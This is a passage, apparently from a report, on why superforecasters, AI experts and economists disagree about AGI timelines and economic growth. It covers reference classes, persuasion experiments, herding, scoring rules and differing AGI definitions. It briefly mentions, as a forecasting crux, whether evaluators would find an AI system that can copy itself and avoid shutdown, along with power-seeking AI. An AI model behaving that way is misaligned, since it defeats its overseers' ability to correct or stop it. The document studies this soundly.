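The economist Robin Hanson used similar reasoning but reached a much later date than the superforecasters. In a 2012 post on Overcoming Bias, he described asking experienced AI researchers how far their own subfield had come towards human-level ability in the previous twenty years. They typically said 5–10% of the way, and most had noticed no acceleration. At that rate, human-level AI would take two to four centuries.

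Asking researchers about the past twenty years of their own subfield is a sensible way to avoid the optimism they show when they forecast, because they saw those years firsthand. In 2016, Hanson made the related argument that alarm about automation comes in bursts every few decades, and that the AI boom of the time would fade as earlier ones had.

The estimate has some serious weaknesses. Hanson asked a small number of people he happened to meet, and nobody knows what 10% of the way to human ability looks like. He also asked in about the year that neural networks began to outperform older methods at recognising images. The estimate also depends heavily on the assumption of a constant pace. Suppose a subfield covered 7.5% of the distance in the twenty years to 2012, and then doubled its progress every twenty years. It would finish in about 2068, which is within a decade of the superforecasters'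 median. The researchers Hanson spoke to hadn't noticed any acceleration, but they might easily have missed one that was just starting.

Hanson has also used a different reference class and reached a more dramatic conclusion than most AI enthusiasts do. In a 2000 paper, he fitted a curve to two million years of estimated world output and found three eras of growth, which he called hunting, farming and industry. Each era grew about a hundred times faster than the one before. He concluded that this pattern weakly suggests a new era could begin within a century, with the economy doubling in days.

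The data on prehistoric output are mostly guesswork, and three eras make a tiny sample. Still, Hanson got a timeline of centuries when he applied the outside view to the speed of AI research, and a possible growth explosion by 2100 when he applied it to the history of growth. Both results could be true, since he thinks computer emulations of human brains might start the next era before ordinary AI catches up. But the difference shows how much an outside-view forecast depends on which history the forecaster uses.

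### The dispute over the outside view

Critics use the term "reference class tennis" for disputes in which one person compares AI to fusion, another compares it to electricity, and neither can prove that their comparison is the right one. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues saw something similar in spring 2023, when they brought together 11 people who were sceptical that AI threatened humanity, nine of them superforecasters, and 11 who were concerned about it. The sceptics tended to start from the assumption that the world usually changes slowly, while the concerned group started from the fact that the arrival of a more intelligent species, such as humans, has often driven less intelligent ones extinct.

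Both starting points are reference classes, and neither is obviously wrong. They had little effect on forecasts of AI's abilities. The median sceptic gave a 90% chance that by 2100 AI would exceed human cognitive performance in more than 95% of economically relevant domains, and the median concerned participant gave 88%. But Rosenberg and colleagues also asked when AI would displace humans as the main force shaping the future, and the concerned group's median answer was 2045, while the sceptics' was 2450. The sceptics' belief that the world changes slowly seems to have delayed their dates for AI's consequences far more than their dates for AI itself.

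Another objection is that counting years ignores how much work goes into each one. A few dozen people worked on AI in 1960, and many thousands did in 2022. Suppose we count equal amounts of research as trials instead of years, with the work done up to 2022 counting as 66 trials. If we assume for illustration that the running total doubles every ten years, the chance of AGI by 2030 rises from 11% to 42% under Laplace's rule, and from 2% to 12% with β = 299. By 2070, the chance is 96% under Laplace's rule and 83% with β = 299.

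This approach can also produce absurd results. Jaime Sevilla and colleagues estimated in 2022 that the computing power used to train leading models had doubled about every six months since around 2010. If equal amounts of computing power are the trials, Laplace's rule gives roughly a 50% chance of AGI with each doubling. A forecaster using it would have put even odds on AGI every six months for twelve years, and AGI never arrived. Davidson also made estimates based on research effort and computing power, but he counted each 1% increase as a trial, so a doubling is always about 70 trials. One XPT team quoted his overall estimates as 8% by 2036, 13% by 2060 and 20% by 2100. The 8% is about twice what the calendar-year formula gives for 2036 with β = 299.

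A commenter on Open Philanthropy's post made a stranger argument for earlier dates. If the number of people interested in AI timelines grows exponentially until AGI arrives, half of them will live during the last doubling, so anyone asking the question is probably close to AGI's arrival. But people in any growing field could reason this way, including the AI researchers of the 1960s, who would have been wrong.

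The trial model also treats every year before success as the same kind of failure. That suits a lottery, where a losing ticket brings nobody closer to winning. But a forecaster who counts only years without AGI has to treat 1990 and 2022 alike, even though AI systems could write passable essays and working code in 2022 and none could in 1990. The main reason to look at benchmark progress is that it at least measures change in what AI systems can do.

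Some XPT teams did treat AI's recent progress as a reference class. One wrote that AI researchers had a strong record of naming tasks that seemed impossible and then achieving them within a decade or two. Another pointed out that Metaculus's date for weak AGI had moved six years closer in 2022 alone. On that evidence, the relevant base rate was how often forecasters had recently underestimated AI, which supported earlier dates. The sceptics' best answer was that benchmarks measure narrow tasks, and progress on many narrow tasks may not add up to general ability.

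Daniel Kokotajlo, who later worked at OpenAI and co-wrote *AI 2027*, argued in a 2021 post, "Taboo 'Outside View'", that people should stop using the phrase. It originally meant using the base rate of a reference class, but he wrote that people had also come to use it for extrapolating trends, deferring to experts, correcting for bias and distrusting anything that sounded weird. Tetlock's results supported only the original technique, but the phrase made the others seem supported too. Kokotajlo wanted people to say what they were doing, for example "I am extrapolating this trend" or "I distrust this because it sounds like science fiction", so that others could judge each method separately.

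His complaint fits the XPT rationales quite well. "Experts are usually too optimistic" is a correction for bias, "the world changes slowly" is a broad trend, and neither is based on a set of cases that can be counted. The method worked in the textbook story because the curriculum expert knew of several similar teams and what had happened to each. With AGI, forecasters have to choose the cases, and they may most easily think of ones that support the date they already had in mind.

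Defenders of base rates can reply that forecasts based on the details of a particular case have a bad record. The planning researcher Bent Flyvbjerg and colleagues studied 258 transport projects and found that rail projects cost on average about 45% more than planned, even though their engineers knew them in detail. Tetlock's 2005 study collected forecasts from 284 political experts over two decades and found that crude rules, such as assuming that each country would carry on as it had recently, did better than the experts. In the interview *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024), Karger, the research director of FRI, says that ordinary people in the Good Judgment Project were as accurate as experts in some domains, and perhaps more so.

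The sceptics in Rosenberg and colleagues' project made a similar point when they doubted theoretical arguments with many steps. An argument with five steps, each 80% likely, is only 33% likely to hold as a whole, though its author usually focuses on the 80%. This is a good reason to be wary of detailed stories about how AI will develop by a particular year. It applies equally to detailed stories about why AI will stall, such as the claim that current methods will run out of data, computing power won't make up for it, and nobody will find a better method in time.

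The evidence for the defence also gives some support to the other side. One of the crude rules that beat Tetlock's experts was to extrapolate from each case's own recent past. A forecaster who applied that rule to AI in 2022 would have extended the benchmark trends. The Forecasting Research Institute also found that superforecasters and domain experts were about equally accurate overall on the 38 short-range XPT questions that had resolved by mid-2025, so the method's advantage over experts elsewhere did not clearly carry over to this tournament.

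## Hands-on use, argument and changes of mind

People who work on AI often have a simpler explanation for the late forecasts than base rates, which is that economists and generalists hadn't used the best systems or were judging AI by outdated ones. Charles Ferguson, a technology investor, accuses mainstream economists of "tunnel vision" in *Those Who Most Need to Understand AI Don't Get It* (2026), though he also thinks young technologists are too optimistic. At a Stanford seminar in October 2025, summarised in Alma Mater's *Why Economists and AI Experts Disagree About the Future*, Tamay Besiroglu made the related complaint that economists mostly study what happens when existing technology gets cheaper and neglect what happens when it gains new abilities.

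Outsiders can learn about recent AI by using a model, by seeing what it does in a demonstration or published test, or by hearing insiders argue about where the technology is going. Someone who uses a model for their own work sees both its successes and its mistakes, but only on today's tasks. A demonstration can cover work the forecaster couldn't set up or judge alone, but the demonstrator chooses what to show. Only the arguments are directly about 2035. The Forecasting Research Institute's experiments tested arguments, so we know much more about the effect of arguments than about the effect of using a model.

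### Months of argument

One XPT question asked whether world output would grow by more than 15% in a single year before 2100. According to Asterisk's *Why can't technologists and economists agree on AI?* (2026), the median superforecaster started at 5% and the median AI expert at 25%. After months of discussion, the experts were still at 25% and the superforecasters had fallen to 2.5%. The experts may have been less sure of their forecast than their unchanged median suggests, since the AI domain experts gave the same event only 5% in the follow-up survey a few months later.

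The persuasion stages lasted nearly three months, but they covered 59 questions, and one superforecaster who took part thought the debate had mostly ended after a couple of weeks. He found that many fellow superforecasters took recent AI progress for the usual hype, and he couldn't get them to look closely enough to see why he disagreed. He did make headway with someone who thought AI could never understand causes, by pointing him to existing work on the mathematics of causality. An expert participant, by contrast, felt that he had persuaded quite a few people by raising points they hadn't considered and clearing up misreadings of the questions.

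Debate did bring the groups together on the cost of the largest AI experiment, where the domain experts cut their forecast from $10 billion to $180 million. This was the tournament's clearest case of successful persuasion, but it seems to have made the experts less accurate, because laboratories have very likely spent more than $180 million on a single training run since then.

The two groups' failure to converge on growth is less strange than it looks. Bayes' rule multiplies a person's odds by the strength of the new evidence, meaning how much likelier that evidence would be if the claim were true than if it were false. A superforecaster at 5% has odds of 1 to 19, and an expert at 25% has odds of 1 to 3. If both see new evidence with a strength of 2, the superforecaster should move to about 10% and the expert to 40%, which widens the gap in percentage points. Bringing the superforecaster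 up to 25% would take evidence with a strength of more than 6, and the two would converge there only if the expert had already taken that evidence into account. The superforecasters actually fell to 2.5%, as we would expect if they had found the debate to be evidence of about two to one against explosive growth.

The Asterisk essayist, who took the sceptical side in the magazine's 2023 debate on explosive growth, says that both sides are still making the same arguments. He thinks the arguments are weak because growth models can produce either result, so people fall back on beliefs formed over a lifetime with almost no evidence about AI. His explanation seems right for growth rates late in the century, but it is less convincing for AI capabilities, where superforecasters have changed their forecasts a great deal since 2022.

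### Eighty hours with the other side

Participants had a better chance to persuade each other in the spring 2023 collaboration between 11 sceptics and 11 concerned participants, which Rosenberg and colleagues published in 2024. It covered only the risk that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, defined as human extinction or a collapse from which humanity would not recover. Over eight weeks, the median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant spent 31. Both groups learned to summarise the other's arguments well.

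The median sceptic's estimate rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, while the median concerned participant's fell from 25% to 20%. Six concerned participants lowered their estimates, and three of them attributed the change to the attention AI risk had begun to receive from policymakers and the public after the release of OpenAI's GPT-4. The sceptics' arguments may therefore have had little to do with the decline.

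The participants also looked for cruxes, questions resolving by 2030 whose answers would change their forecasts the most. One of the best was whether METR, then called ARC Evals, or a similar group would find that an AI system had developed dangerous capabilities such as copying itself without help and avoiding shutdown. Rosenberg and colleagues calculated that the answer would, on average, narrow the gap between a typical pair of opponents from 22.7 to 21.5 percentage points.

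That is a small effect for one of the best questions that 22 people could find in two months. Rosenberg and colleagues give an example of how informative the better questions were for individuals. A concerned participant who puts the risk at 25% thinks there is a 20% chance that something reassuring will happen by 2030. If it does, the estimate drops to 6.2%, and if it doesn't, the estimate rises to 29.7%. Even with a shift this large, the question is only about 5–10% as informative as learning whether the catastrophe will happen. At least half of each group had a question that was this informative for them, but the questions were mostly different in the two groups.

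The concerned group cared most about whether researchers would learn to align AI systems with human intentions. The sceptics cared more about new lethal technologies and about AI systems that sought power in harmful ways. Near-term economic effects and progress in many AI capabilities are often debated, but they weren't strong cruxes. The sceptics, who doubted theoretical arguments, said real demonstrations of dangerous capabilities would change their forecasts.

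This experiment was about catastrophe, so it is only indirect evidence about timelines. Staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project, and others in the effective altruism movement had referred the concerned participants, who were unlikely to be open to the view that the risk was negligible. The experiment still counts against the idea that outsiders disagreed because nobody had explained the case to them properly. GPT-4 had come out in March 2023, so the sceptics could have used the strongest public model throughout, and some probably did.

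### Using the systems

The Forecasting Research Institute didn't design the XPT, the collaboration or LEAP to isolate how using a model affects when a person expects advanced AI. When the XPT began in June 2022, ChatGPT didn't exist, and using a leading language model usually meant opening a developer account. It is plausible that most superforecasters had barely tried one, but it is much harder to say whether this led them to forecast later dates.

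There is some indirect evidence that regular contact with the latest systems did not lead to much earlier forecasts. When the LEAP panel began in 2025, the forecasts of its industry staff and computer scientists did not stand out from those of its economists, although the groups were too small to rule out a modest difference.

Some economists who use AI heavily still expect moderate growth. Jones and Tonetti, for example, relied on ChatGPT for the central data in their paper on automation. The Technology Policy Institute, a Washington think tank, published *AI Wrote a 90-Page Economics Paper Before Lunch* with the economist Jason Furman in November 2026, two weeks after another piece about writing a paper on human research assistants without employing any. Economists like these must know what current models can do, but a model's ability to write a paper quickly gives them little evidence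 of how quickly hospitals and building firms will change.

Personal experience can also mislead. In a 2025 trial by METR, experienced programmers took 19% longer on tasks when they could use AI, but believed afterwards that it had made them 20% faster. A forecaster who relied on that impression would have become more optimistic for a bad reason. A user who tries a weak free model once and gives up makes the opposite mistake.

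Superforecasters have had an unusual chance to judge AI at their own work, because researchers now test models on forecasting questions. The fifth wave of LEAP asked them when AI would match their results on one such test, ForecastBench. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* (2026) argues that "bullish" was the wrong word for their answers and that the full report was more cautious than the published summary. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions, so it has a commercial interest in the answer, but its clients and forecasters know the task better than most journalists do.

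The case of Luis Garicano, an economist at the London School of Economics, shows how hard it is to separate the influences. In Mounk's *Luis Garicano on the Economics of Artificial Intelligence*, Garicano says that nobody who had doubted AI's importance could still doubt it after the previous six to eight weeks. He cites new models, the popularity of the programming tool Claude Code, and the falling share prices of software companies. These are, roughly, evidence of the technology's performance, other people's use of it, and other people's opinion of it. He still expects clinical trials and similar bottlenecks to keep growth well below Silicon Valley's forecasts.

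A randomised experiment could separate them. Researchers would recruit economists and generalist forecasters who seldom use frontier models, and ask them when AI will reach some precisely defined capabilities and, separately, how fast the economy will grow. They would then assign each person at random to one of five activities lasting about 20 hours:

- using a current frontier model on their own work
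- using a two-year-old model on their own work
- watching recordings of the current model doing similar work
- reading and discussing insiders' arguments
- doing their own work without AI

Comparing the users of the two models would show whether judging AI by old systems makes people expect advanced AI later. Comparing the users of the current model with the people who watched recordings would show whether hands-on use adds anything to a demonstration. The researchers would ask the same questions again immediately afterward and six months later, in case the enthusiasm faded. They would include some questions that resolve within a year to see whether people who changed their forecasts became more accurate.

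This would be expensive because it would need a large sample. If people's changes in their median year have a standard deviation of eight years, the researchers would need about 114 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a three-year difference between two groups. That is 570 people across all five groups, nearly four times as many as finished the FRI economists' survey.

To test whether using AI changes people's forecasts, researchers would need to give subscriptions to a random half of the LEAP panel. It would be cheaper to ask panelists how much they use AI and see whether those whose use grew the most also changed their forecasts the most. But people who become convinced that AI matters probably start using it more, so a correlation wouldn't show that use had changed their forecasts.

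### The same people a year later

Unlike earlier surveys, LEAP asked the same people the same question twice. In the summer of 2025 and again in April and May 2026, panelists rated AI's likely impact on society by 2040 on the Technological Richter Scale, devised by the forecaster Nate Silver. Credit cards are a 7 ("technology of the decade"), electricity an 8 (the century), agriculture a 9 (the millennium) and the rise of humans a 10. Among the experts and superforecasters, 264 answered both times.

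| Average expected rating for 2040 | 2025 | 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 7.50 | 7.89 | +0.39 |
| Experts | 7.86 | 8.06 | +0.20 |
| Public | 7.18 | 7.25 | +0.07 |

According to the Forecasting Research Institute, 74% of participants stayed within a point of their earlier rating, 15% raised it by more than a point and 11% lowered it by more than a point. So the averages went up mostly through small revisions. The superforecasters' most common choice moved from "technology of the decade" to "technology of the century", which the experts already favoured.

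These are ratings of impact and don't directly measure timelines. By 2026 the experts gave a 35% chance that AI would reach level 9 or 10 by 2040, making it at least as important as agriculture. Yet the same panel's medians imply only about a 20% chance of AGI by 2039. Either many panelists think AI could be that important without meeting LEAP's demanding definition of AGI, or they apply the scale rather loosely.

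Published results seem to explain the increase better than personal use does. In *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, which covers the wave of November and December 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute reported that benchmark results were exceeding most panelists' near-term forecasts. In the XPT, superforecasters had underestimated AI progress more than experts had, so they probably had more to correct, and their ratings moved about twice as far. The sceptics in the 2023 collaboration had also said that demonstrations would move them more than theory. If hands-on use were the main cause, the public should have moved more, since millions of people had started using AI by then. However, many of them use only free versions for simple tasks.

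Social proof, people's tendency to believe something because others do, could still have played a part. In the 2023 collaboration, one of the most informative questions for both groups was whether their own peers would change their minds by 2030. Rosenberg and colleagues think this is mainly because a trusted peer's change of mind suggests there is important new information, and less because people want to fit in.

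The journalist Dylan Matthews once dismissed AI forecasts partly because he assumed that mainstream institutions would be reacting if the subject mattered, according to Velikov's summary of his essay *The AI People Have Been Right a Lot*. He treated the institutions' silence as evidence, but they may have been waiting for each other.

But copying can't explain the whole change in LEAP, because both superforecasters' and experts' ratings rose. If the two groups had only moved towards each other, the experts' higher ratings would have fallen. Something outside the groups probably raised both, most likely new results, although growing press coverage could also have influenced panelists.

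### Economists in public

Individual economists also said more in public in 2026. On 13 July, the Stanford Digital Economy Lab released "We Must Act Now", a four-sentence open letter with more than 200 signatories, including 16 Nobel laureates. ABC News' *Economists say 'we must act now' on AI's economic impact* (2026) quotes its opening, "AI may become radically more powerful over the next 10 years", and its warning that this could transform the economy more than the Industrial Revolution did, in much less time.

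The letter doesn't show that economists changed their forecasts. The signatories included computer scientists and executives from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, and the text states only that these things may happen. An economist who gave rapid AI progress a 14% chance by 2030, the average in the FRI economists' survey, could have signed it without changing any forecast. The headline of Lichtenberg's *'We are driving in the fog'* (2026) is probably a fair description of what many signatories believed. The letter also can't have caused the change in LEAP, which was complete two months earlier.

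HeadTopics' *Economistas revisan proyecciones de crecimiento por inteligencia artificial* makes a stronger claim. It reports from a 2026 conference at Brown University in honour of the Nobel laureate Peter Howitt that economists' scepticism had fallen drastically within months, and that most of those who study the subject systematically now consider explosive growth a viable scenario. This is weak evidence about the profession, because the article cites no poll and HeadTopics is a news aggregator.

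Charles Jones, who had recently joined Anthropic, presented moderate simulations in which US growth rises from 2.1% in 2020 to 3.2% in 2050 and 4.8% in 2075. Income per person in 2050 would be about 15% above the current trend, and growth would not explode until around 2150. The 2075 growth rate is nearly twice that in the main simulation of his paper with Tonetti. But Jones, who now has as much access to insiders as any economist, is still presenting a path on which little changes for decades.

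Other economists have changed how they talk about AI's capabilities more than they have changed their growth forecasts. Introducing a conversation in June, Paul Krugman said that "even skeptics have to admit" how impressive AI's progress was (Krugman 2026, *Talking With Azeem Azhar*). In an interview on Empiricrafting, Kevin Bryan, a co-author of the FRI economists' survey, discusses why economists should defer to technologists about scaling regularities, the steady gains that models make as developers add computing power.

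In August, Daron Acemoglu told Fortune (2026) that AI still needed "a lot of detailed babysitting" and that there was little evidence of wide adoption beyond coding. By October he wrote that there was no doubt about current models' "impressive capabilities", in an exchange that Gans (2026) collected in *The Acemoglu-Gans Exchange on AI*. These two statements are compatible, and neither brings his view much closer to that of the laboratories. In the same exchange he objected that the laboratories, in pursuing these capabilities, may be creating "distorted intelligence" rather than superintelligence. He also thinks the debate wrongly equates intelligence with goal-driven, autonomous behaviour, which even plants and insects show. He describes intelligence as general-purpose and usually well adapted to its environment.

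More time with a chatbot would not answer every economist's doubts. Diane Coyle, a Cambridge economist, complains in the Bennett School of Public Policy's *Why we won't live in an 'AI economy'* (2026) that studies of AI concentrate on how much it will raise productivity and rarely address what the extra productivity will be for. She argues that growth comes from satisfying people's needs and wants. She could accept all the laboratories' claims about their models and still ask what people would want to buy with the results.

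In spring 2026, the newsletter Faster, Please! wrote in *AI's phony war?* that economists "for the most part, haven't budged", and pointed to official US forecasts of growth below 2% for the next decade. That seems true of the profession's central growth forecasts, and official forecasters have particular reason to wait for changes in the data. Meanwhile, insiders have begun to make their case directly to these institutions. Brown (2026), in *Tech leaders tell Fed chairman Warsh how AI could transform the economy*, describes a Federal Reserve conference in San Francisco in November at which technology executives reported major productivity gains and the investor Marc Andreessen warned that regulation could limit AI's economic impact. The executives know their own companies well, but they chose the examples and benefit if the Fed believes them.

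Economists risk less by discussing radical change openly now that sixteen laureates have signed a letter about it. Some of the new public statements may therefore come from people who had privately held these views for years, and a survey that began in 2025 can't show how many.

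## Reputation, professional norms and scoring rules

If some economists kept their early forecasts for advanced AI private for years, part of the gap since 2022 came from differences in what people were willing to publish. A cautious forecast was probably safer for an economist's reputation. An economist who wrongly predicted ordinary growth would have made the same mistake as most of the profession, while one who wrongly predicted explosive growth would have looked foolish alone. John Maynard Keynes wrote of investors in 1936 that worldly wisdom teaches that "it is better for reputation to fail conventionally than to succeed unconventionally".

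### Herding

Scharfstein and Stein (1990), in *Herd Behavior and Investment*, modeled this idea with managers who copy one another's investments and ignore their private information. Able managers tend to notice the same things, while poor ones are misled in different ways. When a manager contradicts the previous one, people therefore suspect that at least one of them is a poor manager. If he copies the previous manager and the investment fails, people can blame bad luck that misled able managers too.

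*The strategy of professional forecasting* (Ottaviani and Sørensen, 2006) showed that forecasters can have a reason to shade their forecasts even when they have nobody to copy. Suppose the public expects growth of 2% in some future year, an economist's own research points to 6%, and both sources are equally reliable. Her honest forecast is 4%, and readers who think she is honest can work back to the 6%. But she expects growth of 4%, so she expects them to conclude later that her research was two percentage points too high. She would look better informed if they thought her research had pointed to 4%, which they would infer if she published 3%.

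Readers who understand this will stop taking her number at face value, so the trick stops working. Ottaviani and Sørensen conclude that forecasts become less precise rather than biased towards the consensus. Marinovic, Ottaviani and Sorensen (2013), in *Forecasters' Objectives and Strategies*, describe an outcome in which readers can trust a forecaster about the direction of a change but not its size. The economists' open letter of July 2026, which warned of possible radical change without giving a figure, would fit that description, but so would a letter from people who honestly didn't know how large the change would be.

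The pull towards the consensus should be strongest when nobody will check the forecast. Marinovic and colleagues note that a forecaster who cared only about reputation would always repeat the public expectation if nobody could compare the forecast with the outcome. A professor's forecast for 2050 is close to that case.

How firm the public expectation is also matters. *Looking into Crystal Balls*, a laboratory experiment by Meloso, Nunnari and Ottaviani, found that people who wanted to seem well informed were more likely to report truthfully when the outcome was more uncertain. Economists share a firm expectation that growth will be about 2% but have no such expectation about when AGI will arrive, so herding should distort their growth forecasts more than their capability forecasts. In the FRI survey, economists' capability forecasts matched the AI experts' and their growth forecasts were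 modest, which fits this pattern. But economists who sincerely believed that bottlenecks would limit growth would have given the same forecasts.

If only the most accurate forecaster gets noticed, being right along with everybody else brings little reward, so people exaggerate whatever is distinctive in their own view. Marinovic and colleagues looked for both herding and this kind of exaggeration in *Business Week*'s yearly survey of US growth forecasts, and found that forecasters gave their private information significantly more weight than honest ones would. That is evidence against herding, at least in forecasts of next year's growth. However, overconfidence would produce the same pattern, and the incentive to stand out may not apply to academics' forecasts for 2050, which nobody ranks.

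Economists have also won attention with bold claims about AI, both optimistic and skeptical. Acemoglu's 2024 estimate became famous largely because it was so small, while Goldman Sachs expected generative AI to raise world output by 7% over a decade. Tyler Cowen, an economist at George Mason University, called OpenAI's o3 model AGI in April 2025 but still expected AI to add only about half a percentage point to annual growth. Since he was willing to call o3 AGI, fear of sounding strange probably doesn't explain his growth forecast.

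Herding also pushes forecasters towards whatever their colleagues believe, which need not be a late date. Laboratory staff face a similar accusation of bias towards early dates, because their colleagues expect AGI soon and their shares are worth more if investors expect it too.

### What economists can publish

Academic economists' standards of evidence can hold down published estimates even when nobody is hiding a belief. Since the 1990s, the leading journals have favoured "identified" effects, where the researcher can separate cause from coincidence, usually through a randomised trial or a natural experiment such as a law that applied in one state but not in the next. Nobody can run a trial of an AI system that doesn't exist yet, so an economist who wants a well-founded figure has to start from trials of existing tools and scale up the results by the share of work those tools suit, as Acemoglu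 did. This produces an estimate of what those tools would do if they never improved, but readers often take it as a forecast of what AI will do.

The trials are also old by the time they appear in print. Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond studied customer-support workers whose employer introduced an assistant based on GPT-3 in 2020 and 2021. They released a working paper in 2023, and the *Quarterly Journal of Economics* published the article in 2025, so a productivity figure taken from the journal that year was evidence about a tool that predated ChatGPT. Economists mostly read working papers, which shortens the delay, but this one still came out about two years after the tool.

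The delay biases estimates downwards only if newer models help workers more than older ones did. That is probably true in general, but not in every study. In METR's 2025 trial, AI slowed programmers down even though they were using much newer models than those in earlier studies. The delay also explains little about surveys, because economists answering them can take account of a model released the week before. It explains low published estimates of AI's near-term effects better than it explains late forecasts for advanced AI.

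### How tournaments reward honesty

Superforecasters earned their reputations under a system that rewards accuracy directly. The usual measure is the Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950. It is the square of the difference between the probability a forecaster gave and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better. The last column of this table gives the average score a forecaster should expect if they believe an event has a 10% chance.

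| Probability reported | Score if it happens | Score if it doesn't | Expected score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.9801 | 0.0001 | 0.0981 |
| 10% | 0.8100 | 0.0100 | 0.0900 |
| 20% | 0.6400 | 0.0400 | 0.1000 |

Forecasters get the best expected score by reporting the probability they believe. Someone who believes q and reports p expects a score of q(1−q) + (p−q)², where lower is better. The forecaster controls only the second term, which is zero only when p equals q. Statisticians call a rule with this property proper. Under a proper rule, a superforecaster who believes 10% cannot improve their expected score by writing 1%.

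But the penalty for being wrong about an unlikely event is small and slow to appear. Suppose the XPT's AI domain experts were right to give 9% on the Bostrom question for 2030, where the superforecasters gave 1%. Someone who always says 1% would have the better score on 91% of such questions. Someone who always says 9% would need about 100 independent questions of this kind to have a 90% chance of being ahead overall. A good tournament record is therefore weak evidence that a forecaster was right to say 1% rather than 9%.

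Prizes for rank can remove the incentive to report honestly. In a contest with only one question, a forecaster who thinks an event is 10% likely but reports 1% will, nine times out of ten, beat everyone who honestly reports 10%. Over hundreds of questions, this shading hurts a forecaster's score more than it helps, so most superforecasters probably didn't qualify this way. Sempere (2022), in *Better scoring rules*, complains that Metaculus, Good Judgment Open and other platforms use flawed rules, and proposes three replacements that would also encourage forecasters to cooperate.

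### Paying people to predict each other

The XPT paid forecasters for accuracy on nearer events, but a Brier score can't be calculated until the outcome is known. For distant questions the tournament relied on reciprocal scoring, which rewards people for predicting one another's forecasts. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022) had recommended this method in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* as a supplement to ordinary scoring.

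The reasoning, as Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday 11/15* explains it, is that if everyone expects the others to aim for accuracy, the most accurate answer is the natural one to agree on. But forecasters can also agree on an inaccurate answer. Karger and colleagues give the example of three forecasters who must estimate how many people pandemics will kill in the next century and win a prize only if their answers match. Careful modelling would lead them to 500 million and a quick search to 100 million. If all three lazily write zero, they also win, and none of them gains by changing. Karger and colleagues propose including at least one person whom the others know to be conscientious. For AGI, the lazy shared answer would probably be that the world carries on much as it is.

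In their experiment, reciprocal scoring matched Brier scoring on the main measure of accuracy and did slightly worse on a second measure, which used each person's whole range of estimates. But the experiment is a poor test of whether the method pulls answers towards the consensus. The 1,284 participants forecast quantities such as the weather and oil prices about four weeks ahead. People can look up recent values of such quantities, so they rarely disagree about them as deeply as the XPT's participants did about AI.

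In theory, a prize for guessing colleagues' average forecast should pull forecasts toward what the public expects. The economist whose research points to 6% when the public expects 2% would average the two, so her own best estimate is 4%. She would therefore expect her colleagues' research to point to 4% on average. She would also expect them to average that with the public 2%, as she did, so she would answer 3%, the same figure she would have published to protect her reputation. If she thought they were guessing about each other too, she would answer closer to 2%. Karger and colleagues have a proof that forecasters will report their own best estimates, but it assumes that there is no shared public expectation beforehand.

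Karger and colleagues recognise that reciprocal scoring can reward people for ignoring what only they know, such as an article in a language few others read, or for copying a bias they expect in others. They recommend large teams that share information. If each of 50 people on the other team has a 10% chance of finding the article, the chance that they all miss it is only 0.5%. This works less well for an unusual judgement about where AI is heading than for facts that someone can look up.

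The XPT reduced this problem by asking for people's own forecasts separately from their predictions of other participants' answers. The economist could write 3% for her colleagues and 4% for herself. People who spent months working out what others thought may still have drifted towards those views. The superforecasters' answers to the Bostrom question did converge during the tournament, but debate within teams could have caused that even without prizes.

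The follow-up survey is a better check because it offered no prizes. In it, the superforecasters' median estimate of the chance of a year with 15% growth was 3.8% by 2070, slightly higher than the 2.5% by 2100 they gave at the end of the tournament. The prizes may therefore have lowered the tournament figure somewhat, but 3.8% is still far below the AI experts' 25%, so reciprocal scoring can't explain most of that gap.

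In announcing the tournament's results, the Forecasting Research Institute also reported that the people who were best at predicting others' views gave lower estimates of the risk of extinction. They may have been better forecasters in general, or they may have done well because most participants thought the risk was low, and someone with a common opinion can predict other people's answers fairly well by assuming that they agree. The organisers also found signs of distortion in the opposite direction. The participants most worried about AI made especially extreme forecasts about the distant future but not about the next few years, which the organisers linked to the risk of embarrassment being lower for distant forecasts.

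### Telling sincere caution from strategic caution

Most of the evidence for strategic caution about AI is inferred from models of other professions. The FRI economists' survey comes closest to a direct test. It published results only as group medians and ranges, so no respondent had to defend a personal forecast in public, yet the median economist still expected modest growth. If a large share of economists had been hiding a belief in explosive growth, the survey should have shown it. However, it paid respondents by the hour rather than for accuracy, and no fee could have rewarded accurate forecasts for 2050.

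Privacy may also matter less than it seems. According to Marinovic and colleagues, industry experts say that economic forecasters often send anonymous surveys the same numbers they have already prepared for publication. This saves effort and keeps the survey's editor from catching inconsistencies. Marinovic and colleagues did find that forecasts in one anonymous US survey were more spread out than those in a survey that printed names. Publicity may have made the named forecasters conform, but Marinovic and colleagues suggest that the anonymous forecasters might have been exaggerating more. Neither explanation is certain, because different people answered the two surveys.

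The clearest test of whether economists' caution is strategic or sincere would compare the forecasts that the same economists make in public and in private. The Clark Center, which already publishes its panellists' answers by name, could ask them when AI will reach a precisely defined capability and how fast the economy will grow, with a random half answering in confidence. A few months later, the two halves could swap conditions and answer new questions of the same kind. If economists are cautious to protect their reputations, their private forecasts should be bolder. The difference should be largest among economists without tenure, if they resemble less experienced stock analysts, who stay closer to the consensus in studies that Marinovic and colleagues review. If economists' caution is sincere, their answers should be much the same in both conditions.

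## Different milestones under one name

Forecasters who report exactly what they believe can still give dates decades apart, because they may be dating different milestones. Nearly every study since 2022 has used its own definition of AGI or something close to it. The XPT and its follow-up survey help show how much this matters, because superforecasters from one pool answered questions using several of these definitions within a few months.

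### Three answers from the same superforecasters

The superforecasters' median date for "advanced AI" was 2060, but they gave AGI only a 13% chance by 2070 and transformative AI only 3.8%. Their views can seem cautious or dismissive, depending on which milestone is quoted.

The wordings that Hadshar reproduces explain much of this. A system could pass the four "advanced AI" tests (of conversation, general knowledge, programming and a video game) even if it was very expensive to run and nobody used it. AGI meant "any scenario in which cheap AI systems are fully substitutable for human labor", or a comparably profound transformation, "in economic terms or otherwise". Human labour includes plumbing and nursing, so full substitution requires good, cheap robots as well as software. Transformative AI was defined by a year of 15% growth, which depends on how the economy uses AI.

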